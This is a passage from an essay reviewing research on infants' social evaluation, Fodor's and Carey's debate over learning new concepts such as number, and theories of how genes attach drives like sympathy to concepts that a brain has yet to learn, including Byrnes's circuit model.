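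In the first experiment, one ball approached another in one film and backed away from it in the other. In the second, a ball twice started to climb a slope and slid back, and then another ball pushed it either to the top or to the bottom. Half the babies in both of these experiments saw control films in which the ball that would have been approached, helped or hindered never moved by itself, so it did not seem to be an agent. The third experiment repeated the helping and hindering films with new babies, but had no control group because the first author changed universities and lost access to newborns.

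| Films | Babies | Seconds on approach or helping | Seconds on avoidance or hindering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach and avoidance | 18 | 44.5 | 25.1 |
| The same, with a lifeless ball | 18 | 30.6 | 30.8 |
| Helping and hindering | 18 | 45.6 | 30.1 |
| The same, with a lifeless ball | 18 | 31.6 | 37.5 |
| Helping and hindering, repeated | 18 | 45.2 | 28.2 |

In each of the three groups that saw two self-moving balls, 14 of the 18 babies looked longer at the friendlier film. The differences are large, and the researchers registered their plan for the repeat experiment in advance. Newborns have had almost no chance to see anyone help anyone else, so the result is hard to explain by learning.

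It is less clear what the babies responded to. In the helping film, the second ball pushes the climber the way it was already trying to go, and in the hindering film it pushes the climber the other way, so the babies may simply prefer movements that agree with each other. The control films do not rule this out, because a lifeless ball has no direction of its own to agree with. Geraci and colleagues accept that the babies may have responded to one agent's alignment with another rather than to anything moral.

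In the second experiment's control films, babies looked longer on the first trial at the ball pushing a lifeless object down (22.8 seconds) than up (12.9 seconds), so they had some preference about pushing even when there was no one to help. With the self-moving balls, the preference for helping appeared only on the first trial of that experiment (27.5 seconds against 12.8), though in the repeat it was similar on both trials. With 18 babies in each group, some of this is probably noise.

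### Looking is not choosing

The newborn study and ManyBabies measured different things, so their results do not contradict each other. The newborns looked at events as they happened. The ManyBabies infants had to remember which character had done what, recognise both characters, and want one of them enough to reach for it. An infant could find helping more interesting to watch without disliking the hinderer.

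*Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, July 2026) measured where infants looked, but still required them to remember what each character had done. In the study, 24 infants watched a puppet show over video calls. A bear dropped its ball, and one rabbit always rolled it back while another always ran off with it. When both rabbits then appeared together for 30 seconds, infants looked at the helper for 10.1 seconds on average and at the hinderer for 6.6, and 22 of the 24 looked longer at the helper.

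This shows that infants can distinguish helpers from hinderers even on video. The choice of story may also matter, since an earlier meta-analysis found larger effects with the ball than with the box. But the infants in this study were eleven months old, and Spelke agrees that infants of that age can start to understand social goals, so the study doesn't help to decide between her view and Hamlin's.

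In the study's second experiment, one rabbit behaved the same way four times and then did the opposite once. Infants spent 54% of their looking time on the more helpful rabbit, which was not reliably more than half, although another analysis of the same data did find a preference. When the inconsistent act came first, Woo and colleagues found no preference. Adults easily judge that someone who helped four times out of five is fairly helpful. If infants do evaluate characters, one inconsistent act disrupts their evaluations much more than it disrupts adults'.

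Looking times are also ambiguous. Researchers take longer looking as a sign of surprise in the experiments with rods and reaches, but as a sign of liking in the experiments with helpers. Only the first kind of experiment sets up an expectation and then breaks it. Even so, an infant who stares at a helper could like the helper, or could be puzzled or curious. The choice test was supposed to settle this, which is why its failure in the ManyBabies study matters so much.

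### Is core knowledge learned, perceptual or unexplained?

A three-month-old has already had a long time to watch people. If infants worked out that some bodies have goals just by watching how bodies move, they would be an example of a learner that starts with physical concepts and goes on to learn others. Spelke's account requires the system for agents to be innate, by which she means that it works the first time an infant gets usable information about an agent.

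Her best evidence that complex abilities can be innate comes from animals. Rats raised in the dark avoid an apparent drop the first time they see one. Newly hatched chicks that have never seen an object represent objects much as human infants do. Some similar evidence exists for social events. Female chicks with no visual experience may keep away from an aggressor more than from its victim, and human newborns look longer at hand movements with a goal than at ones without. None of this shows that newborns expect agents to be efficient, as three-month-olds were found to, so the three-month-olds could have learned this in their first weeks.

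Moore and Lewkowicz (2024), in *How do babies come to know what babies know?*, object that Spelke treats core knowledge as simply a product of evolution and leaves out the process that builds it in each infant. Spelke replies that they set an impossible standard, because researchers would have to treat every kind of stimulation as possibly crucial until someone ruled it out. That is a fair point about the burden of proof, but it does not explain how core knowledge develops. She does offer a guess about this. Before mice open their eyes, their brains produce activity that resembles what they will see when they move around. Spelke suggests that something similar might simulate solid bodies moving and colliding before birth.

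The psychologist Brian Scholl proposes that core knowledge is just perception. Adults who watch Heider and Simmel's triangles automatically see them chase and fight, and what adults see closely matches what infants seem to know. Spelke answers that nobody can perceive the bond between two people, or a place that is out of sight, yet infants and animals keep track of such things. This dispute matters less to a designer than to psychologists, because a learner without the human visual system would still lack the concept "agent" even if that system supplies it as automatically as it supplies "red".

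Experience changes how infants treat people. Jenkin and Markson (2024), in *Learning in the Social Being System*, describe infants in Singapore who had caregivers of another race and who increasingly preferred faces of that race between three and nine months. They conclude that the social system learns much more than the other core systems do. Spelke believes that experience changes only face perception and, later, explicit beliefs, while the core system stays the same. She admits that these predictions are largely untested, and they will be hard to test as long as she can attribute any change to perception or belief. She suggests recording activity in the deeper brain structures where she thinks core knowledge resides.

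Other critics, Margolis and Laurence (2024), argue in *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate* that infants start with many more abilities than Spelke's six systems provide, including ways to represent what is merely possible. A concept of harm that compares what happened with what would have happened needs such an ability. Spelke partly agrees. When rats reach an unexpected obstacle, the cells that track their location fire in sequences that match several alternative routes, so some way of representing possibilities may well be innate.

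### What infants have besides physics

The evidence that infants start with a concept is strongest for goals. By three months, infants expect agents to act efficiently, and no one has shown how they could learn this from moving bodies alone. Infants attend to social partners even earlier, within days of birth, though it is less certain that young infants represent lasting bonds between people. The evidence is weakest for early evaluation. Newborns watch some friendly interactions longer than unfriendly ones, but this doesn't show that they approve of them, and the best test of infants' choices found no preference for helpers.

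Infants also get hungry, feel pain and calm down when someone holds them, though few of these experiments measure such reactions. Some events are therefore good or bad for infants before they have any concept of good or bad. Newborns become more distressed when they hear another newborn cry than when they hear a recording of their own cry. Spelke acknowledges that her book doesn't cover what babies know about themselves. How infants' reactions become attached to particular people and events is a separate problem about what genes can specify.

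An infant is therefore a poor model of a learner that has only physical concepts. This is true even if Spelke is right that infants can't form the concept of helping until they are ten months old, because on her account they build it from a system for goals, a system for shared experience, and the speech of people who already have the concept.

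## Number words: whether learning can add new concepts

In Spelke's account, infants start with more than physical concepts, but most people assume that children learn concepts such as mortgage and informed consent later. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, however, argued that learning never gives anyone a new basic concept.

### Fodor's argument

Fodor changed the details of the argument between 1975 and 2008, as Rule and Piantadosi explain in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (2025), but its core goes roughly as follows:

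1. To learn a concept, a learner forms hypotheses about it and tests them against evidence.
2. The learner can form hypotheses only from concepts it already has.
3. So anything it learns in this way is a combination of concepts it already has.
4. A basic concept is not a combination of other concepts.
5. Therefore, nobody can learn a basic concept.

In a typical experiment on concept learning, people see some shapes that are "daxes" and some that are not, and work out that a dax is anything small or red. They can do this only because they already have the concepts "small", "red" and "or". On Fodor's view, they have merely found out which available concept the experimenter had in mind.

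A learner with only physical concepts could learn "lift" from a definition, because x lifts y if x causes y to go up. It could learn "harm" this way only if harm also had a physical definition, and every definition so far has needed something else, such as a measure of welfare. If Fodor is right, more experience would not help. A neural network would not help either, because training only selects one setting of the network's weights from a range that its design fixes in advance. Someone would have to install the concept. Fodor accepted that a person could in principle get a concept without learning it, for example through brain surgery, and a programmer could do something similar to a machine.

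But the argument seems to prove too much. Fodor believed that most single words express basic concepts, because attempts to define them in simpler terms keep failing. If he was right, the argument implies that the concept "carburettor" is innate, even if it takes the right experience to bring it out. The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected that evolution could not have anticipated every environment people would live in. Fodor himself admitted in 1981 that he was unconvinced by the conclusion. These doubts are a good reason to suspect that one of the argument's steps is wrong, but they don't show which one.

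### From "three" to every number

The psychologist Susan Carey accepts that most everyday concepts are basic, but denies that all learning is hypothesis testing or that every new concept must combine old ones. In *Precis of the origin of concepts*, Carey (2011) argues that children can build systems of concepts more powerful than the ones they started with. She calls the process Quinian bootstrapping, after W. V. O. Quine. A child first learns a set of symbols and how they relate to each other, and only later gives the symbols meaning. Carey (2004) uses the positive whole numbers as the main example.

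Many young children can recite the number words up to "six" or higher without knowing what they mean. Researchers test their understanding by asking them for a certain number of toys:

| Stage | Asked for one | Asked for two | Asked for three | Asked for five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-knower | one | a handful | a handful | a handful |
| Two-knower | one | two | a handful | a handful |
| Three-knower | one | two | three | a handful |
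| Full counter | one | two | three | five |

*Bootstrapping in a language of thought* (Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2012) reports that children spend about a year learning the first three or four number words one at a time. Then, at about three and a half, they suddenly understand all the other words on their counting list. If they were only associating each word with a quantity, they would presumably learn "five", "six" and "seven" one at a time too.

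Carey's explanation starts with two systems that infants already have. One keeps track of up to three or four individual objects, and the other estimates larger quantities, so neither can represent exactly seven.

The child first memorises the count list as a string of sounds. These words are placeholders, because the child knows their order but not the quantities they stand for. Next, the child links "one", "two" and "three" to mental models of small sets, written {X}, {X, X} and {X, X, X}. To check whether "two" applies to some biscuits, the child pairs them off with the items in the model. The child then notices that moving one word along the list goes with adding one object to the set. Finally, the child assumes this holds for the whole list. "Five" now means one more than four, although the child can't hold a mental model of five separate things.

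A placeholder has some meaning. Children who don't yet know what "four" means will still point to a picture of several balloons, not one with few, when asked for four. But knowing what kind of word it is may not help a child much in learning what the word means. *Beyond Fast Mapping* (Carey, 2011) describes two studies in which children heard "chromium" used for olive green, in contrast with the word "red". Every child whose vocabulary changed learned that "chromium" was a colour word, but only 2 of 34 had fully matched it to olive green by the end.

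### A program that learns to count

Critics complained that Carey's account was too vague to test. Piantadosi and colleagues therefore wrote a computer model that learns number words, although it differs from Carey's account in some ways. Each hypothesis in the model is a short program that takes a set of objects and returns a number word. The model can build programs from 15 basic operations:

| Kind | Operations |
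|---|---|
| Size of a set | test for exactly one, two or three elements |
| Sets | take one set away from another; combine sets; find their overlap; select one element |
| Logic | and; or; not; if |
| Count list | next word; previous word; check whether two words are the same |
| Recursion | run the whole program again on another set |

None of these operations turns the concept of a number into the concept of the next number. The "next word" operation only gives the following word in the memorised list.

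The model uses Bayes' rule to choose between programs, as an observer does to choose between goals in inverse planning. The prior probability is higher for short programs and for those that reuse the same parts. Recursive programs get an extra penalty because they need more memory and computing time.

The data are simulated pairs of sets and words. Word frequencies come from recordings of adults talking to children aged 20 to 40 months, in which 68% of the number words up to ten were "one", 14% were "two" and 6% were "three". In the main example, the speaker uses the right word with probability 0.75 and otherwise picks any of the ten at random. A program that returns the right word assigns a probability of 0.775 to the word the child hears, compared with 0.1 for a program that returns no answer and 0.025 for one that returns a wrong word. Giving no answer is therefore better than guessing,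 which is why the model, like a child, leaves the later words without an exact meaning for so long.

With little data, the best program says "one" for single objects and gives no answer for anything else. Larger sets eventually justify adding a line for "two" and then a line for "three". After that, the model switches to a program of a different kind:

count(S) = "one" if S has one element; otherwise next(count(S with one element removed)).

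If S contains three ducks, the program removes a duck and runs again on the remaining two, then removes another and runs again on the last duck. That run returns "one". The program then moves one word along the list for each duck it removed, and so returns "three". The same line works for any set, as long as the list has enough words.

The switch happens because evidence about larger sets gradually outweighs the penalty on recursion. Only about 12% of the number words are for sets of four or more, where a three-knower has no answer. At these settings, an average observation multiplies the odds of the recursive program over the three-knower's program by about 1.16. The penalty in the main example is a factor of e⁻²⁵, so about 165 observations would cancel it. Fewer are needed because the recursive program is also shorter.

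Piantadosi and colleagues chose the size of this penalty, so the model does not predict when real children make the leap. With no extra penalty, the model makes the leap right after "one", and with a very large penalty it stays at "four" for a long time. But the stages come in the same order across penalties spanning 19 orders of magnitude.

### Which operations do the work

Riley, Savelson and Singh (2023), in *Cognitive Primitives and Bayesian Number Word Learning*, reran the model with some of the size tests removed or added:

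| Change | Learned to count? | Effect on the stages |
|---|---|---|
| No test for one | no | never got past "three" |
| No test for two | yes | learned "two" and "three" together |
| No test for three | yes | leapt straight from "two" to the whole list |
| No test for two or three | yes | leapt straight from "one" to the whole list |
| Extra test for four | yes | added a four-knower stage |

These runs were much shorter than the original ones, so a failure might only mean that the search needed more time. But the pattern makes sense, because the tests for two and three produce the stages seen in children, while the finished program needs only the test for one, recursion, a way to remove one element, and a way to get the next word on the list. Riley and colleagues point out that removing one element seems to presuppose the idea of the number before. The model therefore doesn't have to learn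 what "one more" or "one fewer" means, only that each word on the list stands for one more than the word before it.

A learner with only physical concepts could have all 15 operations if we also allow it logic, since the non-logical ones concern objects and sequences of sounds. It could then learn to count using words such as "seven" that do not name any position, motion or force.

### Was the concept there all along?

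In *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*, Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006) object that Carey's account is circular. They imagine twins, Fran and Jan, who can recite the words up to "nine" and know what the first three mean. Both work out that each word means one more object than the word before it. Fran then learns the usual list, but Jan learns one that goes back to "none" after "nine", so she says that a plate of 21 cookies has "one". Jan follows the rule as faithfully as Fran, but her numbers repeat. The rule therefore leads to the ordinary numbers only if a child also learns a list that never repeats, and bootstrapping doesn't explain how children learn that.

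The computer model answers part of this objection. It can express a number system that starts again after "five", and it learns that system if the data fit it. With ordinary data it learns normal counting, because the program for the circular system is longer and makes worse predictions. But this assumes that the list of number words is itself normal. Piantadosi and colleagues leave open how children learn that there is always a new word, and suggest that it is the most concise conclusion from the words they have heard. One child instead told a researcher that the numbers end at "million and ninety-nine" and then go back to zero.

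The philosopher Georges Rey makes a more general objection in *Innate and Learned* (2014). He argues that a child has to understand an analogy to use it, and that any finite set of examples fits infinitely many rules, so the child must already be able to express the right one. Rey concludes that bootstrapping can make a concept available for use but cannot increase what a mind is able to express. In *Can Bootstrapping Explain Concept Learning?* (2017), Jacob Beck also asks Carey to say exactly how the process works, but he thinks her account can avoid circularity. On his interpretation, an empty symbol gets a new meaning from constraints on how the mind computes with it, so the child never has to state a hypothesis that contains the new concept.

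Carey's *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* gives two main replies. One is that Rey's sense of "having a concept" is empty. If people have every concept they could eventually use, then everyone agrees that babies have the concept of a quark, and there is nothing to argue about. The important question, on Carey's view, is which concepts a child can think with now. This is a convincing point about children, but it addresses a different question from Fodor's.

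Her other reply is that much learning involves no hypotheses. An animal that becomes ill after eating a new food avoids that food afterwards, and people can memorise a phone number. These are good counterexamples to Fodor's first step. But the animal could already taste the food, so its aversion is not obviously a new concept.

The computer model doesn't refute Fodor either, because its counting program combines operations the model had from the start. It supports the narrower claim that a learner can start without a function for the next number and still come to use a system of number concepts it had not used before.

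### What a mind can express and what it can find

Rule and Piantadosi argue that both sides have been asking about the wrong kind of power, which is what a mind can express in principle. Some very simple systems, even idealised colliding balls set up correctly, can carry out every possible computation given enough time and memory. People can learn and reason about such systems, which suggests that human minds can express every computation too. If concepts are computations, then no concept, innate or learned, could add to what a human mind with unlimited time and memory can express.

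Real minds have limits, however. Suppose someone can combine only five symbols at a time and needs a concept that takes six. If they first build two useful groups of three and name each one, they can combine the two names, so learning has let them form a concept they couldn't form before.

Finding a program in parts can greatly reduce the search. With 15 operations, there are about 2 × 10³⁵ possible programs of 30 symbols, far too many to search. If the program consists of three parts of ten symbols, and the learner can tell when it has found each part, it has to search fewer than 2 × 10¹² sequences. A learner gets this benefit only if the parts are useful by themselves or someone points them out. The order of lessons also matters. *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* (2024) describes a learner that stores and reuses parts of its earlier ideas, and predicts that it will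 learn different concepts if it sees the same evidence in a different order.

History also suggests that people can take a very long time to find a concept they could have expressed. *Nothing from Something* (2026), a paper on whether a language model can discover zero, notes that the mathematician Brahmagupta formally defined zero as a number only in 628.

For a learner with physical concepts, this rules out the most pessimistic reading of Fodor's argument. If the learner can also run any computation on its physical data, and some program can compute harm from physical facts, the learner can express that program. But it can express a vast number of other programs just as well, and nothing in physics identifies which one computes harm.

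### A model that invents a new kind of number

In the 2012 model, the learner makes the leap because it gets more evidence about larger sets, whereas Carey thinks that children make it by noticing an analogy. *One is a dot, two is a pair, three is a trend*, by Das, Cheyette and colleagues, builds this analogy into a model. The draft, on Das's website, is undated but cites a page retrieved on 31 January 2026, so it dates from 2026.

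The model starts with Carey's two number systems and a memorised count list. Each system is a type in the programming sense, meaning a set of possible states and the operations that apply to them. For a three-knower, going from "one" to "two" in the list matches adding an object, and so does going from "two" to "three". Storing the meaning of "one" and the rule that each next word adds one object takes less memory than storing three separate meanings. The model then extends the rule beyond the number of objects it can keep track of by creating a new type in which "five" means one more than "four".

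This explains some findings that the older model can't. Extra practice at counting one to three objects helps three-knowers make the leap, although they already know those words. Children who speak Slovenian, which has a grammatical form for two things, learn "two" early but don't make the leap any sooner. The new model also has stages after the leap. Many children who can count out nine toys still can't say whether six or nine is more, perhaps because they have to count up to both numbers from one.

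Das and colleagues present the model as an answer to Fodor, but the model searches only 75 candidate systems, including the right one. They reply that children start with a general ability to define new types but can't easily use it until symbols from their culture suggest how. This is a plausible account of how children find number concepts, but it still assumes that they could already express them.

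### What would replace the count list for "fair" or "consent"?

The count list helps children because its order matches something they can check in the world. For "fair", the closest equivalent may be dealing out sweets, one for you and one for me. A child could learn this as a game and later notice that everyone ends up with the same number. A learner with only physical concepts could do this too, but it would learn "equal", not "fair". Baumard, Mascaro and Chevallier (2012) found that even three- and four-year-olds can give more to someone who has contributed more, although they also like equal shares. Repeating the dealing routine will not teach a learner to consider effort or need, because the routine involves neither.

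The placeholder for "consent" might be the rule of waiting for a yes and stopping at any objection. Someone could learn this rule before understanding why anyone follows it. But a learner with only physical concepts could treat "yes" as a code like the one that opens a keypad lock.

The relations between the words are therefore not enough to fix their meaning. In the number model, the test for a single object connects the whole list to the world. Consent would need a similar starting point, such as a way to recognise that someone is willing, and harm would need a way to recognise that someone is badly off. Carey doubts that learners can build even simpler psychological concepts than these from movement. The psychologist Jean Mandler proposed that infants extract concepts such as goal-directed action from patterns in space and time. In *Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity, and Bootstrapping*,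 Carey replies that a learner could certainly store the pattern of several paths ending at the same place, but asks what would make that pattern represent a goal. Her own theory treats the concepts of agent and goal as innate.

Number is also an unusually favourable case because the right program is short. A learner that prefers simple programs therefore gets from three examples to the whole list. The same preference would not help it learn the concept of cruelty if McDowell is right that cruel acts share no pattern an outsider could recognise.

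### How children learn moral words and rules

People learn some moral rules in a way that resembles the number model. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) asks how people learn that a rule forbids doing something but not letting it happen. Suppose a narrow rule forbids ten kinds of act, and a broad rule also forbids ten ways of letting the same things happen. If a child hears five examples of violations, all of them acts, those examples are 2⁵ = 32 times as likely under the narrow rule, because under the broad rule each example would have only a one-half chance of being an act. Nichols and colleagues found that nearly all the violations in a sample of speech to children were acts. Adults who learned made-up rules from examples made similar inferences.

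This offers an alternative to the idea that people are born with the distinction between acting and allowing. But the evidence about inference comes from adults, and the hypotheses already contain the concepts of acting, allowing and forbidding. Statistics helped people choose the scope of a rule, much as data help a learner choose between counting programs, but didn't teach them the concept of forbidding.

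Children take "wrong" to mean more than whatever adults object to. Smetana (1981) asked children aged two and a half to five about hitting and about breaking nursery rules, such as where to sit. They were more likely to say that hitting would be wrong even without a rule against it than to say the same of breaking the nursery rules. They may learn this difference partly from what happens afterwards, because a child who gets hit cries or protests, while usually only an adult minds where someone sits. A physical learner could record the crying but would need some reason to treat it as more important than the scrape of a chair.

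What adults say can still lead children to judge an action wrong when they have not seen it harm anyone. Rottman, Young and Kelemen (2017) told seven-year-olds about strange actions that seemed to hurt nobody. The children were more likely to call these actions wrong after hearing an adult say that the actions were disgusting or caused anger, and hearing general moral principles had an even stronger effect. When asked to explain, the children often mentioned someone's welfare, even if the adult had not. They apparently connected the new rule to a concern for welfare that they already had.

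For fairness, the starting point may be a child's own reaction to getting less. Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015) let pairs of children in seven societies accept or reject unequal shares of food. Children in all seven societies came to reject offers that gave them less than their partner, but older children in only three also rejected offers that gave them more. If children start by objecting to getting less themselves, culture seems to affect how far they extend that objection to other people.

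Understanding a rule doesn't guarantee that a child will care much about it. In a study by Smith, Blake and Harris (2013), children aged three to eight said that they should share stickers equally, but only the seven- and eight-year-olds did. The younger ones correctly predicted that they would keep more for themselves, so they had not misunderstood the rule or overestimated their willpower. Apparently they cared less about the rule than about the stickers.

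## Genes: attaching wants to concepts a brain has not yet learned

The younger children who kept most of the stickers understood fairness but did not yet care much about it. Most people come to care about fairness, their friends and being respected. Genes must contribute to this, since no upbringing would produce the same concerns in a lizard.

It is hard to see how genes attach wants to concepts that a brain has to learn. Genes can build a simple detector, such as one for sweetness, and connect it to a reward signal, because the nerves from the tongue reach roughly the same place in every brain. But a child develops the concept of a friend over years, and the neurons that represent it may differ from one child to the next. Genes cannot connect those neurons to a reward signal in advance, just as the programmers in Arbital's example could not tell beforehand which numbers in a machine's memory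 would stand for diamond.

### Chicks and newborn babies

Chicks have a simple version of this problem, because a chick has to follow its mother but its genes don't describe her in particular. Johnson, Bolhuis and Horn (1985) showed chicks raised in darkness either a rotating red box or a rotating stuffed jungle fowl, the wild ancestor of the chicken, for a total of 100 minutes. A third group saw only a white light. Two hours later, the chicks preferred the object they had seen. The preference for the fowl was stronger at 24 hours than at two hours in every group, including the chicks that had seen only the light.

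A chick becomes attached to a conspicuous object it has seen, through a learning process called imprinting, and is also innately attracted to things that look like a hen. Damage to one region of the forebrain removes most of the learned preference for a box but hardly affects the preference for a fowl, so the two preferences seem to depend on different parts of the brain. The innate detector is crude and responds mainly to a head and neck. Johnson and Horn (1988) found that chicks were about as attracted to a stuffed duck, or even to a polecat (which eats chicks), as to a fowl. This rarely matters in a nest, because the nearest large thing with a head and neck is usually the mother.

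Human babies have similar biases. Goren, Sarty and Wu (1975) moved head-shaped boards in front of 40 newborns whose median age was nine minutes. The babies turned their eyes and heads further to follow a simple drawing of a face than scrambled features or a blank board. Reid and colleagues (2017) tested fetuses by shining three dots of light into the wombs of 39 women in late pregnancy. The fetuses turned towards a face-like triangle of dots 40 times and towards an upside-down one 14 times, though critics have questioned the study's methods.

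Simion, Regolin and Bulf (2008) showed two-day-old babies moving dots of light that marked the joints of a walking hen. The babies, who had presumably never seen a hen, looked longer at these dots than at dots that did not move like an animal, and longer when the hen was upright than when it was upside down. Chicks hatched in darkness also approach such dots, but they approach dots marking the joints of a walking cat just as readily.

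According to a widely held theory, the face detector turns a baby's eyes towards faces so that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, gets many faces to learn from. A programmer could describe any of these detectors in terms of shape and motion, so a learner with only physical concepts could have them too. None of them contains the concept of a mother or a person, so the learning system has to supply it, and it learns the right concept only if the right things are nearby. For example, the goslings that imprinted on the zoologist Konrad Lorenz followed him instead of a goose.

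### Turner's argument that learned concepts are out of reach

In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner (2022) argues that genes can't directly do much more than this. A person's model of the world is probably in the cortex, which probably starts out with random connections. If so, there is no fixed place where the concept of death will form, so genes can't build a circuit that detects thoughts about death and triggers fear. The same goes for thoughts about cheating on a partner or about someone's higher status. Genes could build a detector for cute faces because signals from the eye arrive at a predictable place.

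Turner argues against the idea that concepts form in predictable places relative to one another, with the concept of a person always a certain distance from the areas that detect edges and shapes. Turner points out that the brains of people who are blind from birth are organised very differently, so a circuit wired to the concept's usual place would not connect to it, yet blind people care about others as much as anyone.

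This is a good argument against fixed locations, but a circuit could also identify a concept by when it becomes active. One critic suggests that genes might specify a few conditions, such as that death follows serious illness and resembles dreamless sleep, and then connect fear to whichever neurons fit them best. But "illness" is a learned concept too. Children also often need an adult to tell them that death isn't just a long sleep, which would be surprising if they had an innate way to pick it out. And anyone who wants anything has a reason to fear death without a special circuit, since they can't get what they want when they are dead.

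Another commenter defends proxy matching, a method modeled on imprinting. Genes build a simple detector that roughly coincides with the right concept early on, and the learned concept then takes over. Sexual aversion between siblings may work this way, with childhood familiarity standing in for kinship. In Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated children grew up together in small groups. Joseph Shepher (1971) studied nearly 3,000 kibbutz marriages and found only about 14 between members of the same group. If familiarity explains this, the proxy attached the aversion to non-relatives because the environment was unusual.

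Turner accepts that imprinting works, but argues that it never involved an inaccessible concept, because it relies on things a chick can see. Turner also can't think of a proxy that would reliably pick out "someone is cheating me". Proxies do look much less promising for cheating, which has no typical shape or sound.

Another objection is that animals had circuits for regulating hunger, danger and mating long before they had a cortex. The cortex learns partly by predicting what those circuits will do to the body, so the concept of an armed stranger becomes linked to fear without anything having to locate that concept in the brain. Turner agrees that the essay should have discussed this, but asks for evidence that it extends to abstract concepts. Turner's estimate of the chance that genes can detect several thoughts of this kind ranged from 3% to 8% in 2022, then rose to 30% in 2024 after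 the discovery of gradient routing, a training method that controls which parts of a network learn what.

*The heritability of human values* (2022) makes a different criticism, that people's values are partly heritable. But genes could affect values by making simple drives stronger or weaker, without detecting any particular thought. A comment on the article estimates that describing the brain's innate reward circuits would take thousands of lines of code, whereas describing everything an adult likes might take billions. Humans have roughly 25,000 genes and 100 trillion connections between neurons, or about four billion connections per gene. Genes can't specify those connections one by one, so most of the detail has to come from learning.

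### Byrnes's account, step by step

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has tried to work out how simple circuits could produce concern for other people. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and starts out random, and a steering subsystem in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which genes specify in detail. The steering subsystem produces rewards and bodily reactions. The patterns in the cortex are unlabelled, so the steering subsystem has no access to what they mean.

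Suppose Ana is thinking about lunch when her colleague Tom walks in looking tense. On Byrnes's account, this happens:

1. Innate detectors in Ana's brainstem respond to Tom's face, voice and walk, and switch on a signal for the presence of another person.
2. A small learning circuit, which Byrnes calls a short-term predictor, learns which patterns in the cortex go with that signal. In future, a message from Tom can switch the signal on when nobody is in the room.
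3. The detectors also drag Ana's attention from lunch to Tom. As a result, the predictor links the signal to thoughts about Tom and not to thoughts about sandwiches.
4. Other predictors have already learned, from Ana's own life, which patterns in her cortex go with stress or pleasure in her body. When the signal for another person comes on, her brain stops attending to her own body for a fraction of a second. The patterns for feelings then settle into whatever fits her thoughts about Tom, and a predictor gives the output for stress. Since the signal for another person is on, the steering subsystem treats the stress as Tom's.
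5. The steering subsystem converts Tom's apparent feelings into a reward or punishment for Ana.

The predictors in the fourth step must stop learning at that moment. Otherwise the calm state of Ana's own body would count as evidence that their output was wrong, and they would gradually learn not to respond to other people's stress.

Byrnes draws the last step as a diagram, but it is roughly a multiplication:

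reward = f × a × p,

where p is how pleased the other person seems, a is how important the encounter feels, and f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. With made-up numbers, if Tom is a friend (f = 0.8), the encounter matters (a = 1) and he seems miserable (p = −1), Ana gets a reward of −0.8 and has a reason to cheer him up. If he is a rival with an f of −0.5, his misery gives her a reward of 0.5. The value of f can change with experience, perhaps rising when good things happen around someone.

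The same circuit could also make people want respect. When Tom looks Ana in the eye, the detectors in her brain respond strongly, and at that moment he is usually thinking about her. She therefore gets many of her largest rewards when someone is pleased while thinking about her, and she learns to want whatever brings this about. Her genes never have to locate the concept of respect. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes names the four resulting kinds of reward:

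| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: she wants them to be happy | Approval: she wants them to think well of her |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: she wants them to suffer | Provocation: she wants to pick a fight |

Byrnes has changed his mind several times. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022) only tried to indicate what kind of algorithm to look for, and he now says a later attempt was wrong. He used to think that people most want approval from those they admire, but now thinks they most want it from those who make an encounter feel important, such as a boss. In 2025, he explained why the predictors have to act before the reward is calculated. If only seeing a spider were punishing, an animal would learn to close its eyes to feel better. Because thinking about a spider is also punishing,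 closing its eyes doesn't help. For the same reason, people can go on worrying about a friend who has left the room.

### What is known and what is conjecture

Some of the parts certainly exist. The superior colliculus, in the brainstem, responds to simple visual patterns and turns the eyes towards them, and the amygdala learns which sights and sounds go with danger. The locus coeruleus, a tiny group of cells, can raise or lower arousal within half a second. In the hypothalamus, one group of neurons is active when an animal is hungry and another when it is full, and each group inhibits the other. Byrnes proposes a similar pair for friends and enemies, but he says in the discussion under *Social drives 2* that, as far as he knows, nobody has found it.

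No one has found the signal for another person either. Byrnes guesses that it is in a part of the hypothalamus involved in social behaviour, and he suggests looking for it by tracing the connections from a face detector. The brief loss of attention to one's own body is also conjecture. People are bad at noticing such gaps, as he warns, so introspection can't confirm them. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), the latest version of the paper, still calls the account a sketch. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes asks for experimental data to support what he calls "armchair hypothesizing".

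He is much more confident about the division between learning and steering, which he considers rock-solid. That seems too strong, because if Spelke is right that infants represent agents and objects from birth, the learning subsystem may not start from scratch. But she suspects that this core knowledge sits in older, deeper brain structures, and if it does, the learning subsystem could still start from scratch.

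Behavioural evidence is consistent with this account but doesn't rule out others. Psychologists at USC Dornsife found that people who learned to associate someone's joy with a reward for themselves came to care more about that person, and kept doing so after the rewards stopped. Bartal and colleagues (2014) found that rats freed trapped strangers of a familiar strain but not of an unfamiliar one. Rats that had grown up with a different strain helped that strain and not their own. Their upbringing determined whom they helped, as one would expect if a crude mechanism learned its targets from whoever was around. But Byrnes points out that this kind of helping doesn't require his circuit, since rats might simply find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding.

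The account is also flexible enough to explain many results after the fact. Some people crave approval but feel little compassion, although one circuit is supposed to produce both. Byrnes suggests that in these people the circuit responds to eye contact but rarely to someone across the room. If so, people who are hard to arouse, such as thrill-seekers, should care more about status relative to compassion, but he had not checked whether they do.

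### Millidge's alternative: values as words

Beren Millidge, who works on neuroscience and machine learning, gives innate circuits a smaller role. In his view, values such as justice and loyalty are mainly linguistic concepts. People learn them like other concepts, by learning to predict what others say, and culture largely determines how the concepts relate to one another. Simple rewards such as food and relief from pain give some of these concepts positive or negative associations. People also copy behaviour that others praise. When they deliberate, the front of the brain repeatedly prompts their model of the world with these concepts, much as a program might prompt a language model.

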